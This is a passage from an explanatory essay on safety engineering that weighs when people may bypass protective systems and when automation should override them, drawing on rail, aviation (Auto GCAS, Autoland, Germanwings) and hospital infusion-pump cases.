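Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer who supervised the test, argued in Nuclear Engineering International that cancelling it at the last moment would have made no difference. A court had convicted him over the accident, so he had a motive to blame the design. But his point is plausible, because the blocked signal would have sent the same rods into much the same core slightly earlier. He also said that power had surged rapidly after earlier shutdowns, but operators had dismissed the signals as spurious because nobody could explain them.

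The operators ran the reactor with fewer control rods inserted than the 15 the rules required. No automatic function enforced that limit. The designers had left enforcement to the operators because they judged a person less likely to fail than a purely automatic trip.

### Tolerated routine

On 7 March 2015, the steam locomotive *Tangmere* was hauling a charter train towards Wootton Bassett Junction in Wiltshire, England. It had two protective systems, the Automatic Warning System (AWS) and the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). AWS sounds a horn before a restrictive signal and some speed limits, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't press a button in time. TPWS applies the brakes if the train passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. If either system applies the brakes, the driver must stop the train and call the signaller.

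*Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016), a report by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes how a steam train's crew switched off the Automatic Warning System (AWS) to release the brakes. The driver had his head out of the side window because steam and exhaust blocked his view. He took 4.1 seconds to answer a horn for a temporary speed limit, longer than the 2.7 seconds allowed, so the brakes came on. Because a steam train takes a long time to get moving again, he indicated the problem to the fireman, who opened the AWS isolating cock, a valve near the cab floor. The brakes released after 12 seconds, just before the train passed a yellow signal that the driver did not see.

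Neither man fully understood that the cock also stopped TPWS from braking the train. The train approached the next signal, which was red, at 53 mph. This was above the 45 mph limit for triggering TPWS, so the system commanded the brakes, but without effect. The driver saw the red signal too late and stopped 550 metres past it, across the junction. Another train had gone through 44 seconds before he passed the signal. With TPWS working, the overrun would have been about 420 metres, which would have kept the steam train clear of the other train's track.

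The driver had over 50 years of railway experience and had correctly answered a test question about what to do after an AWS brake application. Isolating the system had still become normal. RAIB had recorder data for only three earlier days of main-line running, and on two of them someone had used the cock to release the brakes. Crew members' estimates of how often this happened ranged from nearly every journey to two or three times in several years.

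The routine probably began as a way to avoid unwanted braking. The horn produced 90 to 95 decibels in a cab where the noise could reach 91, so drivers missed it and the brakes came on. Isolating the system ended the delay at once, almost always without bad consequences. RAIB reports that British trains pass about one in every 50,000 red signals they approach. At that rate, a crew that met five red signals on every trip would wrongly pass one about once in 10,000 trips. Steam crews may do worse than average, but most could bypass the protection for a whole career without learning from experience why they needed it.

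### The case for keeping a manual bypass

Designers could prevent these misuses by removing the bypass, but the operators in several earlier cases needed one. The Lufthansa crew regained normal control of their A321 only by switching off air data units. On *Tangmere*, the cock let another locomotive haul the engine, or let it move after an AWS fault, when the brakes would otherwise have stayed on. Plants also have to test and repair their protective functions, and few can shut down every time.

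People who lack an official bypass tend to improvise one, for example by wedging a float. This is worse because it leaves no trace, whereas a numbered seal on an official bypass valve can show that someone has opened it.

There are stronger objections to bypasses that are too easy to use or that disable too much. The rail standard prohibited an isolating device that the driver could reach from the driving position, but it did not cover a fireman who could reach it in seconds. The reviewer who approved the installation on the steam locomotive *Tangmere* noted that steam locomotives normally carried an inspector and that the isolating valve had a wire seal. By 2015 the operator no longer sent inspectors, and most crew members said they had never seen a seal on the valve. *Tangmere* had a switch that isolated TPWS alone, but none that isolated AWS alone. If the valve had cancelled only the AWS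 brake command, the crew would still have had TPWS at the red signal, even after breaking the rule about stopping.

### Letting automatic actions run

Nuclear engineers try to spare operators from having to diagnose an accident in its first minutes. German rules, for example, require a plant's automatic systems to control the accidents it is designed for without operator help for the first 30 minutes. This requirement applies to the designer and gives operators time to think, but it doesn't by itself stop them from interfering. The US standard for nuclear safety systems, IEEE 603, comes closer to preventing interference. It requires a protective action to run to completion once it has started, and only a deliberate act by an operator may then return the system to normal.

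A 30-minute ban on interference would have helped at Three Mile Island, where the operators throttled the pumps within minutes. But the relief valve stayed open for more than two hours, and operators who still misread the pressuriser could have throttled the pumps once the ban ended. After the accident, the NRC gave operators better instructions, which in the usual case were to keep the pumps running for at least 20 minutes and until the coolant was at least 50°F below its boiling point. The temperature condition tests for the hazard directly, because a reactor that was boiling its coolant away would not have met it.

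The same ban would not have saved Fukushima unit 1, because it would have ended at about 15:22, some 15 minutes before the tsunami, leaving the operators free to close the valve. It would also have forced them to exceed the cooling limit. A rule that the condenser returns to "on" when the power fails would be more useful in this case, although designers must weigh this against the need to isolate a broken pipe.

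The rule does not help when people have disabled the function in advance, as on Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon. At Staines the aircraft would have hit the ground long before any such period ended, but the principle of letting a protective action finish still applies. A lever that worked only after the push had ended would have kept the recovery system available a little longer, but it would also have left the crew with no quick way to counter a false push.

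### Permits, time limits and status displays

In process plants, the IEC standard introduced earlier calls for staff to plan other protection before they bypass a safety function, and to limit how long it stays off. To see why the limit matters, suppose that a function fails in 1 of every 1,000 emergencies. A year has 8,760 hours, so nine hours of bypass a year without a substitute roughly doubles the chance that the function will be unavailable in an emergency. A week raises that chance to about 20 times its original level.

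This calculation assumes that emergencies are no more likely during a bypass than at other times, which is often too optimistic. At Wootton Bassett, noise and poor visibility made the driver miss the horn, which led to the bypass, and also made him more likely to miss a signal. Similarly, the maintenance or test that requires a bypass can also disturb the plant. A time limit should therefore come with a rule about what else may happen during the bypass.

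Permits work only if somebody checks them. The Cullen inquiry found that Piper Alpha's operator, Occidental, was too easily satisfied with its permit system. According to Oil & Gas Journal, the company took the lack of reported problems to mean that all was well. *Tangmere*'s seals were ineffective for a similar reason, because staff did not record their numbers and nobody investigated a missing one.

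An alarm or status light can show that a function is off. Since the 1970s, US nuclear guidance has called for an automatic indication in the control room for each bypassed safety system. But on *Tangmere*, the horn and displays kept working normally with the cock open, while the brake commands had no effect. The data recorder had a channel for the cock, but that channel had not worked for almost 11 months, and the recorder's health light did not show the fault. A light showing that the brakes were disconnected would have corrected the crew's belief that they had only silenced a warning.

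Such a display helps less where people already know that the function is off. Everyone who needed to know on Piper Alpha knew the state of the fire pumps, and the managers of Deepwater Horizon had apparently chosen to inhibit the alarm. In these cases, the useful safeguard would have been a time-limited approval from someone outside the team that benefited from the bypass.

### How well do the controls work?

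The best evidence comes from *Tangmere*'s operator, West Coast Railways. Network Rail, which runs the track, banned the company in April 2015 and let it back in May. The company told RAIB that it now recorded the seal numbers and checked them at successive examinations, downloaded recorder data at least once a year for each driver, and required crews to report every broken seal. It also said that the data had already identified drivers who were slow to answer AWS warnings, and that railway logs showed they had reported the resulting brake applications.

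These results are encouraging, but they come from the company itself. In October 2015, a fireman on another of its locomotives got round TPWS near Doncaster in a way that sealing the valve did not prevent. The locomotive was slowly pushing its coach past a signal. Crews normally switched TPWS off for such movements to avoid spurious brake commands, but the driver had forgotten to. The signal turned red when the coach passed it, and the brakes came on as the locomotive followed. While the driver was on the radio to the signaller, the fireman reset the system by turning its power off and on again, and he had released the brakes about 40 seconds after the brake command. He knew this was forbidden but wanted to save time. The regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, then banned the company from running steam trains until it had fitted an effective way to prevent interference. A newer rail standard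 requires the brakes to stay applied if the power is lost, which prevents this kind of reset by design instead of relying on the crew.

Later, in June 2016, a court fined the company £200,000 and gave the driver a four-month suspended prison sentence (ORR, 2016). A fine may deter managers, but the crew near Doncaster had the recent Wootton Bassett case in mind, and it did not stop the fireman.

British rail figures suggest that leaving protection on reduces risk. Trains passed signals at danger more than 500 times a year in the late 1990s and fewer than 300 times in 2014/15. The estimated risk from these events almost halved between 2003 and 2006, and by 2014 it had fallen by about another quarter. RAIB credits TPWS together with better driving and company policies, so the figures don't isolate the effect of TPWS, and they don't include how often crews switch it off. Published counts of bypasses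 in chemical plants and on offshore rigs are also scarce, so the case for time limits on bypasses there still rests mainly on calculation and on accidents such as Piper Alpha.

The horn on *Tangmere* shows why controls on the bypass may not be enough. The 2015 standard requires new AWS warnings to be at least 10 decibels above the expected noise but no louder than 95 decibels. No horn can meet both requirements in a cab at 91 decibels, and RAIB warned that steam crews could still miss a horn that complied. Until designers find another way to alert drivers, the brakes will keep coming on only because the driver did not hear the horn, and crews will still have a reason to release them.

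## When should a machine take control from a person?

Seals and permits help keep a protective function switched on. Designers must also decide how much power it should have, and whether it should take over when the person does nothing or does the wrong thing. Automatic emergency braking in cars takes over briefly. A takeover replaces the person's command only when the machine detects a hazard, whereas the flight limits on an Airbus act all the time.

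### Two positions on final authority

One position is that a person must always be able to override the machine, because people answer for the outcome even while the automation is in control. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) includes this position in its 14 design rules, which were drawn from a review of 120 articles and revised after practitioners had tried them. The paper ranks takeover as the most assertive thing a machine can do, advises designers to use as little assertiveness as possible, and cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic similarly requires drivers to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances".

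Jalaeian and colleagues accept that people also need the time and ability to intervene, and that an overloaded person may have to answer for actions they could not control. They call for tests of their rules in practice, so the support for this rule is an argument about responsibility, not measured outcomes.

The opposing position is that a machine should act when the person can't respond in time. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) use probabilities to argue for this in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*. Their main example is a driver who has not braked although the car in front is slowing sharply.

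| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| U or S | The situation is really unsafe, or really safe |
| A or NA | The driver is really acting, or not acting |
| "U", "S", "A", "NA" | What the computer concludes, which may be wrong |
| IA | The driver initiates an action after a warning |

The computer first classifies the traffic. Only if it concludes "U" does it check the driver, and only if it then concludes "NA" does it step in, with either a warning or automatic braking. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that errors in the two checks are independent. If the situation is unsafe and the driver is not acting, the chance of avoiding the accident is

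- with a warning, P("U" | U) × P("NA" | NA) × P(IA | warning)
- with automatic braking, P("U" | U) × P("NA" | NA).

Suppose that the computer recognises 95% of unsafe situations and 99% of inactive drivers, and that drivers respond in time to 70% of warnings. A warning then prevents 66% of these accidents and automatic braking prevents 94%. Braking can never do worse on this measure, because both depend on the same two recognition rates and a warning also depends on the driver responding in time.

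Warnings and automatic braking are also equally likely to activate when they aren't needed. When the road is safe and the driver is rightly doing nothing, that probability is P("U" | S) × P("NA" | NA) for both. But unneeded braking does more harm than an unneeded warning, because it could cause a rear-end collision.

The formulas do not weigh these harms or account for how rare hazards are. The invented figures from the opening section can supply the missing information. At the sensitive setting, the machine acted correctly 990 times and unnecessarily 9,999 times in 10 million uses. The table compares a takeover with a warning at that setting.

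| Share of warnings the person acts on in time | Extra accidents that a takeover prevents | Takeover is better if an unneeded one adds less than this share of an accident's harm |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 0.5% |
| 70% | 297 | 3% |
| None | 990 | 10% |

The case for a takeover is strongest when the person is unconscious or has almost no time to act, and weak when most people would respond to a warning. Accuracy also matters, because a function that activates unnecessarily a tenth as often could do ten times as much harm each time it does so and still be worthwhile.

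Inagaki and Sheridan also consider a driver who is about to do something wrong, such as moving into the path of a faster car. The computer has to infer the driver's intent, for example from glances at the mirror, which is harder than detecting a foot on the brake. It could ignore the steering input (hard protection) or stiffen the wheel (soft protection). Hard protection prevents the most accidents, because soft protection works only if the driver gives up the manoeuvre.

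In simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection, even though the computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but are reluctant to let one stop them from doing what they want. They propose letting the person take control back, as soft protection does.

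A machine can act first and still give way to a person who objects. The two positions therefore conflict only when the objection itself is the hazard, for example because the person is confused, having a seizure or trying to crash.

### How an F-16 avoids the ground

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted, or unconscious after a hard turn has drained blood from their brain. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such accidents caused 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent them. The Air Force has used it on F-16s since late 2014.

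The system continuously predicts the aircraft's path from its position, altitude and performance, and looks up the height of the ground along that path in an onboard digital terrain map. It must also work out whether the aircraft could still clear the ground if it pulled up now, so that it can time a recovery. Two arrowheads on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other as the margin shrinks.

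If the pilot does nothing, the system takes over at the last moment that still leaves room to recover. It rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control. Pilots can switch the system off before or during a flight. Lockheed Martin also mentions a pilot override but doesn't describe how pilots activate it. The pilot can also add to the recovery. In one case, a student regained consciousness during the pull-up and pulled harder.

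That student had passed out in a turn of more than 8 g and fallen from above three miles to below 4,400 feet. His instructor called "Two recover" over the radio with no effect. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports that the student was less than four seconds from the ground when the system acted. Inagaki and Sheridan's P(IA | warning) was zero for this pilot.

The pull-out formula from the discussion of flight limits shows why an automatic system can wait much longer to act than a warning can wait to sound. An aircraft diving at 60° at 250 metres per second loses about 2,460 feet in a 5 g pull-out, ignoring the time it takes to roll upright. Until the pull-out starts, it falls 710 feet every second. If a pilot needs three seconds to notice a warning and react, the warning has to sound at about 4,600 feet. Fighter pilots often dive to such heights on purpose, so a warning early enough to help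 would often be unnecessary.

### Why avoiding the ground ranks last

The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements, in order of priority.

1. It must do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft depart from controlled flight, exceed the limits of aircraft or pilot, or put them in danger.
2. It must not impede the pilot, who has to be able to fly low, release weapons, dogfight and fly in close formation.
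3. It must avoid collisions with the ground.

FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, from an open-source effort to build similar systems for other aircraft, explains why the system's purpose ranks below the other two priorities. If the system can't verify its data, such as which way up the aircraft is, it inhibits itself, because a recovery based on false data could fly the aircraft into the ground. The original MCAS on the 737 MAX lacked this kind of safeguard. If a system keeps interfering, pilots will switch it off and lose its protection.

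If a design could prevent 98% of collisions but irritated pilots so much that they switched it off on a fifth of their flights, it would prevent only about 78%. A design that triggered later and prevented 90%, but that pilots left on, would prevent more collisions. The abstract of *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

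*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how the designers measured what pilots would tolerate. Test pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached their own comfort threshold. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. From this, the designers calculated a "nuisance budget", the time between the point where pilots would no longer find a recovery premature and the last point where a maximum-performance recovery would still clear the ground. Earlier systems had used height above the ground, but time is a better measure because the same height can be safe in level flight and fatal in a steep dive.

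### Saves and missed cases

When Israel decided to buy the ground collision avoidance system for its F-16s, the head of Lockheed Martin in Israel said in December 2026 that it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). The Air Force had predicted that it would save 10 lives and 14 aircraft over the remaining service life of its F-16s.

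Organizations count Auto GCAS saves differently. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, the Air Force Safety Center credited the system with saving three F-22s, in 2016, 2020 and 2021, while Lockheed Martin counted only the 2020 save. It can be hard to know whether a pilot would have recovered unaided. In the student's case, his instructor could not tell whether the student or Auto GCAS had pulled the aircraft up until they watched the head-up display recording.

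The number of accidents that still happen would be better evidence. DefenceTalk reports 34 F-16 ground collisions and 24 deaths between 1992 and 2004, or about 2.6 collisions a year. The FAA VAIL Project claims that there have been none in the more than eight years since the Air Force fitted the system. At the old rate there would have been about 21, though the amount and type of flying have changed since then. If true, this is strong evidence, but the project promotes such systems and cites no accident records for the claim.

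The designers aimed for a system that would have prevented up to 98% of past accidents, so it will inevitably miss some. In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, which at the 95% confidence level is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.2%. But planned tests don't include every fault that can keep the system from detecting a danger.

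On 6 January 2026, an F-16V disappeared at night off Taiwan's east coast. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that the pilot had told controllers of a fault in the mission computer, which left him unable to see his flight path or altitude. The aircraft did not have Auto GCAS, and the accident led to calls to install it faster. But Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), pointed out that Auto GCAS takes its data from the same computer and could not have acted if that computer had failed. The pilot may have needed help because his data was missing, but a system that puts doing no harm first would do nothing without that data.

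### Do pilots trust a system that takes over?

Auto GCAS worked by the early 1990s but did not enter service for two more decades. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from ASASI, the Australian air safety investigators' society, mentions fierce resistance from pilots, but this was not the only cause of the delay. Shapiro reports that the Air Force halted the programme because of accident statistics that Pete Mapes, a military doctor and pilot, later found unusable because they did not relate accidents to hours flown. Mapes's own analysis helped to revive the programme.

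Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. The pilots cared most about unneeded recoveries, and accepted the system much more readily once they had seen that these were rare. They also trusted the system because it had proved reliable in their own tests, because the arrowheads let them anticipate it, and because its wings-level 5 g pull-up is what they would have done themselves. Their job gave them far more experience with the system than most pilots get.

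The evidence from ordinary squadrons is more limited. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* surveyed 142 active-duty F-16 pilots and found that those who thought the system easy to use also tended to think it useful, though the relationship was only moderate. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes plans for a four-year study of how operational pilots' trust develops.

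Too much trust is also a risk. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who think the system will always save them may fly more aggressively, and could use the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground they can go. The system's accident record is a reliable guide only if pilots keep flying as they did before. If they use up the safety margin it gives them, it will have to act more often, and its rare misses will matter more.

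### Emergency Autoland

Auto GCAS acts for a few seconds and then returns control. Garmin's emergency Autoland, for light aircraft and business jets, flies the rest of the flight. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot seems unable to respond. A pilot who recovers or never needed it can cancel it by disconnecting the autopilot.

According to the Czech news site Volný, Autoland chooses a suitable airport, avoids terrain and bad weather, and reports the situation to air traffic control. It flies the approach, lowers the landing gear, lands and brakes, and on some aircraft also shuts down the engine. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 types had Autoland.

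Autoland's first reported use in a real emergency was in Colorado on 20 December 2025, when it safely landed a Beechcraft King Air that had lost cabin pressure. The operator later said that the pilots had put on their oxygen masks and deliberately let the system continue. They could have taken over at any time, so this resembled a busy crew's ordinary use of an autopilot. The event is therefore good evidence that Autoland can land an aircraft in a real emergency, but not that it can recognise a pilot who can't fly.

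A healthy pilot can cancel Autoland, so an unneeded activation does little harm and Garmin can use a fairly sensitive trigger. But a passenger with no flying experience could not judge whether to cancel it. A passenger who presses the button because the pilot has collapsed has change authority but cannot fly, and depends entirely on the machine.

### Why an autopilot should not yield to every input

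Auto GCAS and Autoland both give way to the pilot, on the assumption that the pilot's actions are deliberate. The co-pilot's actions were not deliberate on Lufthansa flight 1140, an Airbus A321 carrying 205 people over northern Spain on 17 February 2024. The captain left the cockpit during cruise, and according to Volný, who draws on the Spanish investigators' report, the co-pilot began to have a seizure 36 seconds later. An undiagnosed neurological condition caused the seizure.

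For the next 46 seconds, the co-pilot moved the controls involuntarily. He switched off one of the flight control computers and pressed the right rudder pedal with up to 488 newtons, about the weight of 50 kilograms. The aircraft banked 5° and its heading changed by 2°. The autopilot corrected both and kept the aircraft on its planned route, while the automatic thrust maintained its speed. The aircraft flew for about ten minutes with nobody at the controls capable of flying it.

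The captain tried the standard door code five times and then an emergency code, which opens the door after a delay unless someone inside blocks it. The co-pilot recovered enough to open the door before the delay ended. The captain had been trying to get in for 157 seconds. He diverted to Madrid and landed without injuries.

The autopilot stayed on only because the co-pilot's movements did not exceed the limits at which it disconnects. It disconnected in two of the three similar events the investigators examined, but another pilot was there to take over. If it had disconnected on this flight, the only person at the controls would have been the co-pilot, who was having a seizure.

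At Nagoya, by contrast, the autopilot did not yield to a pilot who was deliberately pushing against it. The force on the controls doesn't by itself show whether a pilot wants control or is convulsing. A lower force threshold for disconnecting the autopilot would help in an accident like Nagoya but make an accident more likely on a flight like Lufthansa 1140.

Designers could avoid this problem by making the autopilot yield to a strong push without disconnecting. The US rule already requires it to yield if opposing the push would create a hazard. The autopilot would then resume control when the force ends, unless the pilot also presses the disconnect button. This would probably work when a pilot pushes during a seizure, because the seizure passes. But it could surprise a pilot who thinks the push has disconnected the autopilot, and confusion about who was in control contributed to several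 of the earlier accidents.

Another approach is to check the effects of the pilot's actions instead of the pilot's condition, as Bainbridge recommended for other kinds of error. Auto GCAS does this by triggering when it predicts a collision, whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted.

### A system that nobody aboard can switch off

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525, an Airbus A320, locked the captain out of the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The autopilot followed a valid command, and the descent stayed within the flight envelope, so the hard limits didn't apply. The co-pilot could also have cancelled any protection that pilots could override.

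After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, engineers proposed an autopilot that nobody aboard could switch off, and the idea returned after the Germanwings crash. Once triggered, it would fly to an airport and land, ignoring all commands from inside the aircraft. This design contradicts the rule that an override must always be available, but its supporters would reply that the rule fails when the person with the override is the danger.

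The technology partly exists. Autoland does most of the job on small aircraft, and Volný notes that Airbus has certified its types from the A300 to the A380 for automatic landing. But an airliner's crew has to set up and monitor the landing, and no function starts it when the crew fails. One European airline made 725 automatic landings in three years. Five did not go entirely smoothly, but none had serious consequences. Near Sydney in September 2025, a Boeing 767 freighter sank below the approach path during a practice automatic landing because of signal interference. Crews monitored all these flights and could step in, so we can't tell from them how safe the landings would be with the crew locked out.

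Unneeded activations are the main problem, because deliberate crashes are so rare. Suppose that someone at the controls tries to crash one flight in 20 million, and that the system always prevents the crash but also takes over wrongly on one flight in a million. In 100 million flights, it would prevent five crashes and lock out 100 competent crews. It does more good than harm only if fewer than 1 in 20 of those lockouts cause a crash. If it takes over wrongly on one flight in 100,000, that limit falls to 1 in 200. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the limit falls quickly as wrong activations become more common.

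The system would also need a rule for bad data. Auto GCAS inhibits itself when its sensor data is unreliable, which protects a healthy crew, but a pilot who wanted to crash could defeat the system by switching off the sensors. To prevent this, designers would have to put the sensors and their power supply out of the crew's reach. That would also keep a competent crew from dealing with a fault the way the crew of Lufthansa 1829 did, by switching off their air data units.

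Giving someone on the ground the power to switch off the automation would not solve the problem. That person would have less information than the crew, could lose the connection, and might have to decide within minutes whether a pilot asking for control back was a victim of a fault or the cause of the emergency. The link would also give attackers a new way into the system.

A narrower option is to fit airliners with a version of Auto GCAS that pilots cannot switch off. It would lock out the crew for only a few seconds at a time, so an unneeded activation would do less harm than losing control for the rest of the flight. On Germanwings 9525, it would have pulled up before the mountains. The co-pilot could have tried again, but the captain would have had more time to get into the cockpit. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, reports that engineers see no reason why airliners could not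 have such a system, but that pilots insist on final authority. Airliners climb less steeply than fighters, so the FAA VAIL Project's designs for slower aircraft choose between a straight climb and climbing turns to either side. The system would still need a way to handle bad data, and it would have to recognise runways so that it did not interrupt normal landings.

Airlines can also reduce the risk without giving a machine more authority. In May 2026, EASA issued a non-binding recommendation that at least two authorised people stay in the cockpit throughout a flight, citing Lufthansa 1140 and Germanwings 9525. On the Lufthansa flight, a second person could have opened the door to the captain at once. On the Germanwings flight, a second person might not have been able to stop the co-pilot by force, but could have let the captain in or made the co-pilot less willing to crash the plane.

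## Do limits and alerts that cannot be overridden work better in hospitals?

Hospitals provide far more data on hard and soft limits than aviation does because they use both every day and their software records how staff respond to each one. Nurses encounter these limits on infusion pumps, which deliver medicine into a vein at a set rate, and doctors encounter them when ordering drugs on a computer.

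### How a smart pump checks a dose

An ordinary infusion pump delivers whatever rate the nurse enters. A smart pump has a drug library, which lists medicines with the concentrations and doses that the hospital normally allows. The nurse chooses the drug and enters the rate, along with the patient's weight if the dose depends on it. The software compares the resulting dose with the library's limits before the infusion starts.

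*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) describes pumps with both soft and hard dose limits. At a hard limit, the infusion cannot start until the nurse changes the settings or stops using the drug library. Nurses can override the pumps' rate-change alert, which appears when a new rate differs from the current one by more than a set percentage.

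The nurse can avoid all three by using basic mode, typing in a rate without choosing a drug from the library, so the software has no dose to check. In the terms used for trains and oil rigs, basic mode isolates the protective function, but it is also an ordinary way to run the pump, for example when the library lacks the fluid a patient needs.

### A tenfold error on each route

A misplaced decimal point can multiply a dose by ten. Newborns are at particular risk because their doses are tiny and depend on their weight, which changes quickly. Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (*Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, 2022) studied a neonatal intensive care unit in Helsinki where staff had reported 601 medication errors and near misses in two years. Of these, 21 involved a wrong infusion rate, and 16 of those caused minor or moderate harm. In one, the prescribed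 rate for norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure, was 0.03 millilitres an hour, but someone set the pump to 0.3.

One of the unit's test cases shows how the pump can respond to such an error. A baby weighing 1 kilogram should receive the opioid fentanyl at 1 microgram per kilogram an hour, which is 0.2 millilitres an hour of the unit's weaker solution. The nurse enters 2.0 instead of 0.2. The table uses the unit's own soft limit of 2.2 micrograms per kilogram an hour. The unit had no hard limit, so the table's limit of 6 micrograms per kilogram an hour is invented.

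| Route | What the pump does | What the baby receives |
|---|---|---|
| Soft limit | Warns, because the rate is above 0.44 ml an hour | The right dose if the nurse corrects the rate, ten times too much if the nurse overrides the warning |
| Hard limit | Does not start, because the rate is above 1.2 ml an hour | Nothing until the nurse corrects the rate or re-enters the infusion in basic mode |
| Basic mode | Starts without a warning | Ten times too much |

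The hard limit would not catch every tenfold error. If the baby should receive 0.5 micrograms per kilogram an hour, the mistaken dose is 5, which is below the invented hard limit, so only the soft limit would produce an alert. To catch such errors with hard limits alone, a hospital would have to set them so low that they blocked some doses patients need.

Kuitunen and colleagues programmed 32 tenfold errors into the pumps, and all of them set off the soft limit. Smaller errors often passed without a warning, because twice a low dose can still be a normal dose for another patient. When they swapped the rates of two drugs, the pumps warned in only 24 of 98 cases. These tests measured whether a warning appeared, not whether a busy nurse would act on it.

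The Helsinki unit chose only soft limits because intensive care patients occasionally need more than the usual maximum dose. Rogers made the same argument for pilots, and it is stronger here because doctors do sometimes prescribe such doses.

### How nurses respond to pump alerts

Souza and colleagues analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Nurses used the drug library for 96% of them, and there was about one alert for every three library infusions.

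| Alert | Alerts per 100 library infusions | Share that nurses overrode | Share of all recorded corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft dose limit | 10.6 | 92.9% | 18.9% |
| Rate change | 20.3 | 97.8% | 13.1% |
| Hard limit | 2.5 | Not possible | 68.0% |

Hard limits made up fewer than a tenth of the alerts but two-thirds of the corrections, in large part because the researchers counted every hard-limit alert as a correction, since the infusion could not go ahead as entered. The alert would have counted even if the nurse then ran the same rate in basic mode.

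The researchers work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps, and their data did not show which drugs set off the alerts, why nurses overrode them or whether any patient came to harm. Many of the overrides were probably right. For example, a nurse who quickly raises a drug's infusion rate because a patient's blood pressure is falling will knowingly set off a rate-change alert. But hospitals with similar use of the library differed widely in how many alerts they had, so some could probably remove alerts without losing protection.

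A smaller study, *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019), examined three years of continuous infusions in a neonatal unit in Cincinnati. Hard limits stopped 160 attempts, some at up to 29 times the maximum dose. Nurses overrode 79% of the alerts for exceeding a soft maximum, but cancelled or reprogrammed the other 2,093 infusions.

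The researchers reviewed 20 of the 160 hard stops by hand. Fifteen were real discrepancies, and in the other five, nurses had apparently entered a high rate on purpose to fill the tubing faster, which could otherwise take an hour. If the same proportion held for all 160, the hard limits caught about 120 errors, though with a sample of 20 the number could be anywhere from about 80 to about 145. Even 80 would be a much larger share than in the invented example that opened the discussion of alarms, where only one in ten activations was needed. A limit set well above any dose that staff would choose deliberately will mostly catch mistakes.

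Alerts also clustered by patient. In one month, a single patient accounted for three-quarters of the alerts, including all 415 for the painkiller hydromorphone. A nurse who has dismissed dozens of alerts for one baby is less likely to notice an important one.

The Cincinnati nurses used basic mode for 13% of infusion starts, partly because the library lacked some of the fluids they needed. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* (Alamer and Alanazi, 2023) describes a hospital where staff outside the intensive care units bypassed the library 34% of the time. The hospital changed some limits that were too strict. In the intensive care units, where pharmacists and nurses could see immediately when someone bypassed the library, staff used it every time. Tighter limits can therefore reduce protection if they lead nurses to use basic mode, and loosening a few limits may do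 more good than forbidding the bypass.

### Alerts in electronic prescribing

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, the software checks the order against the patient's allergies, age, kidney function and other medicines. Most of the alerts it shows are soft, meaning the doctor can override them. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors then checked the records to judge whether the overrides were appropriate.

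| Type of alert | Share of overrides judged appropriate, lowest and highest |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63% to 100% |
| Dose | 44% to 89% |
| Interaction between drugs | 0% to 95% |
| Unsuitable for older patients | 14% to 57% |

The ranges are wide partly because each research team wrote its own criteria. It is therefore hard to tell from a high override rate alone whether clinicians are careless or the alerts are poor. For allergies, the alerts seem to be most of the problem. Doctors commonly override them because the patient has already taken the drug safely.

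*Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a German-language review, reports that intensive care clinicians override about 90% of interaction alerts and that about 84% of those overrides appear appropriate. At those rates, clinicians accept about 10 of every 100 alerts, rightly dismiss about 76 and wrongly dismiss about 14, so they wrongly dismiss more alerts than they accept.

Inappropriate overrides can hurt patients. Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed measured adverse drug events, and all five reported more of them after inappropriate overrides. The reviewers in those studies judged the overrides from patients' records. If they could see which patients had been harmed, hindsight may have made some overrides look worse than they were.

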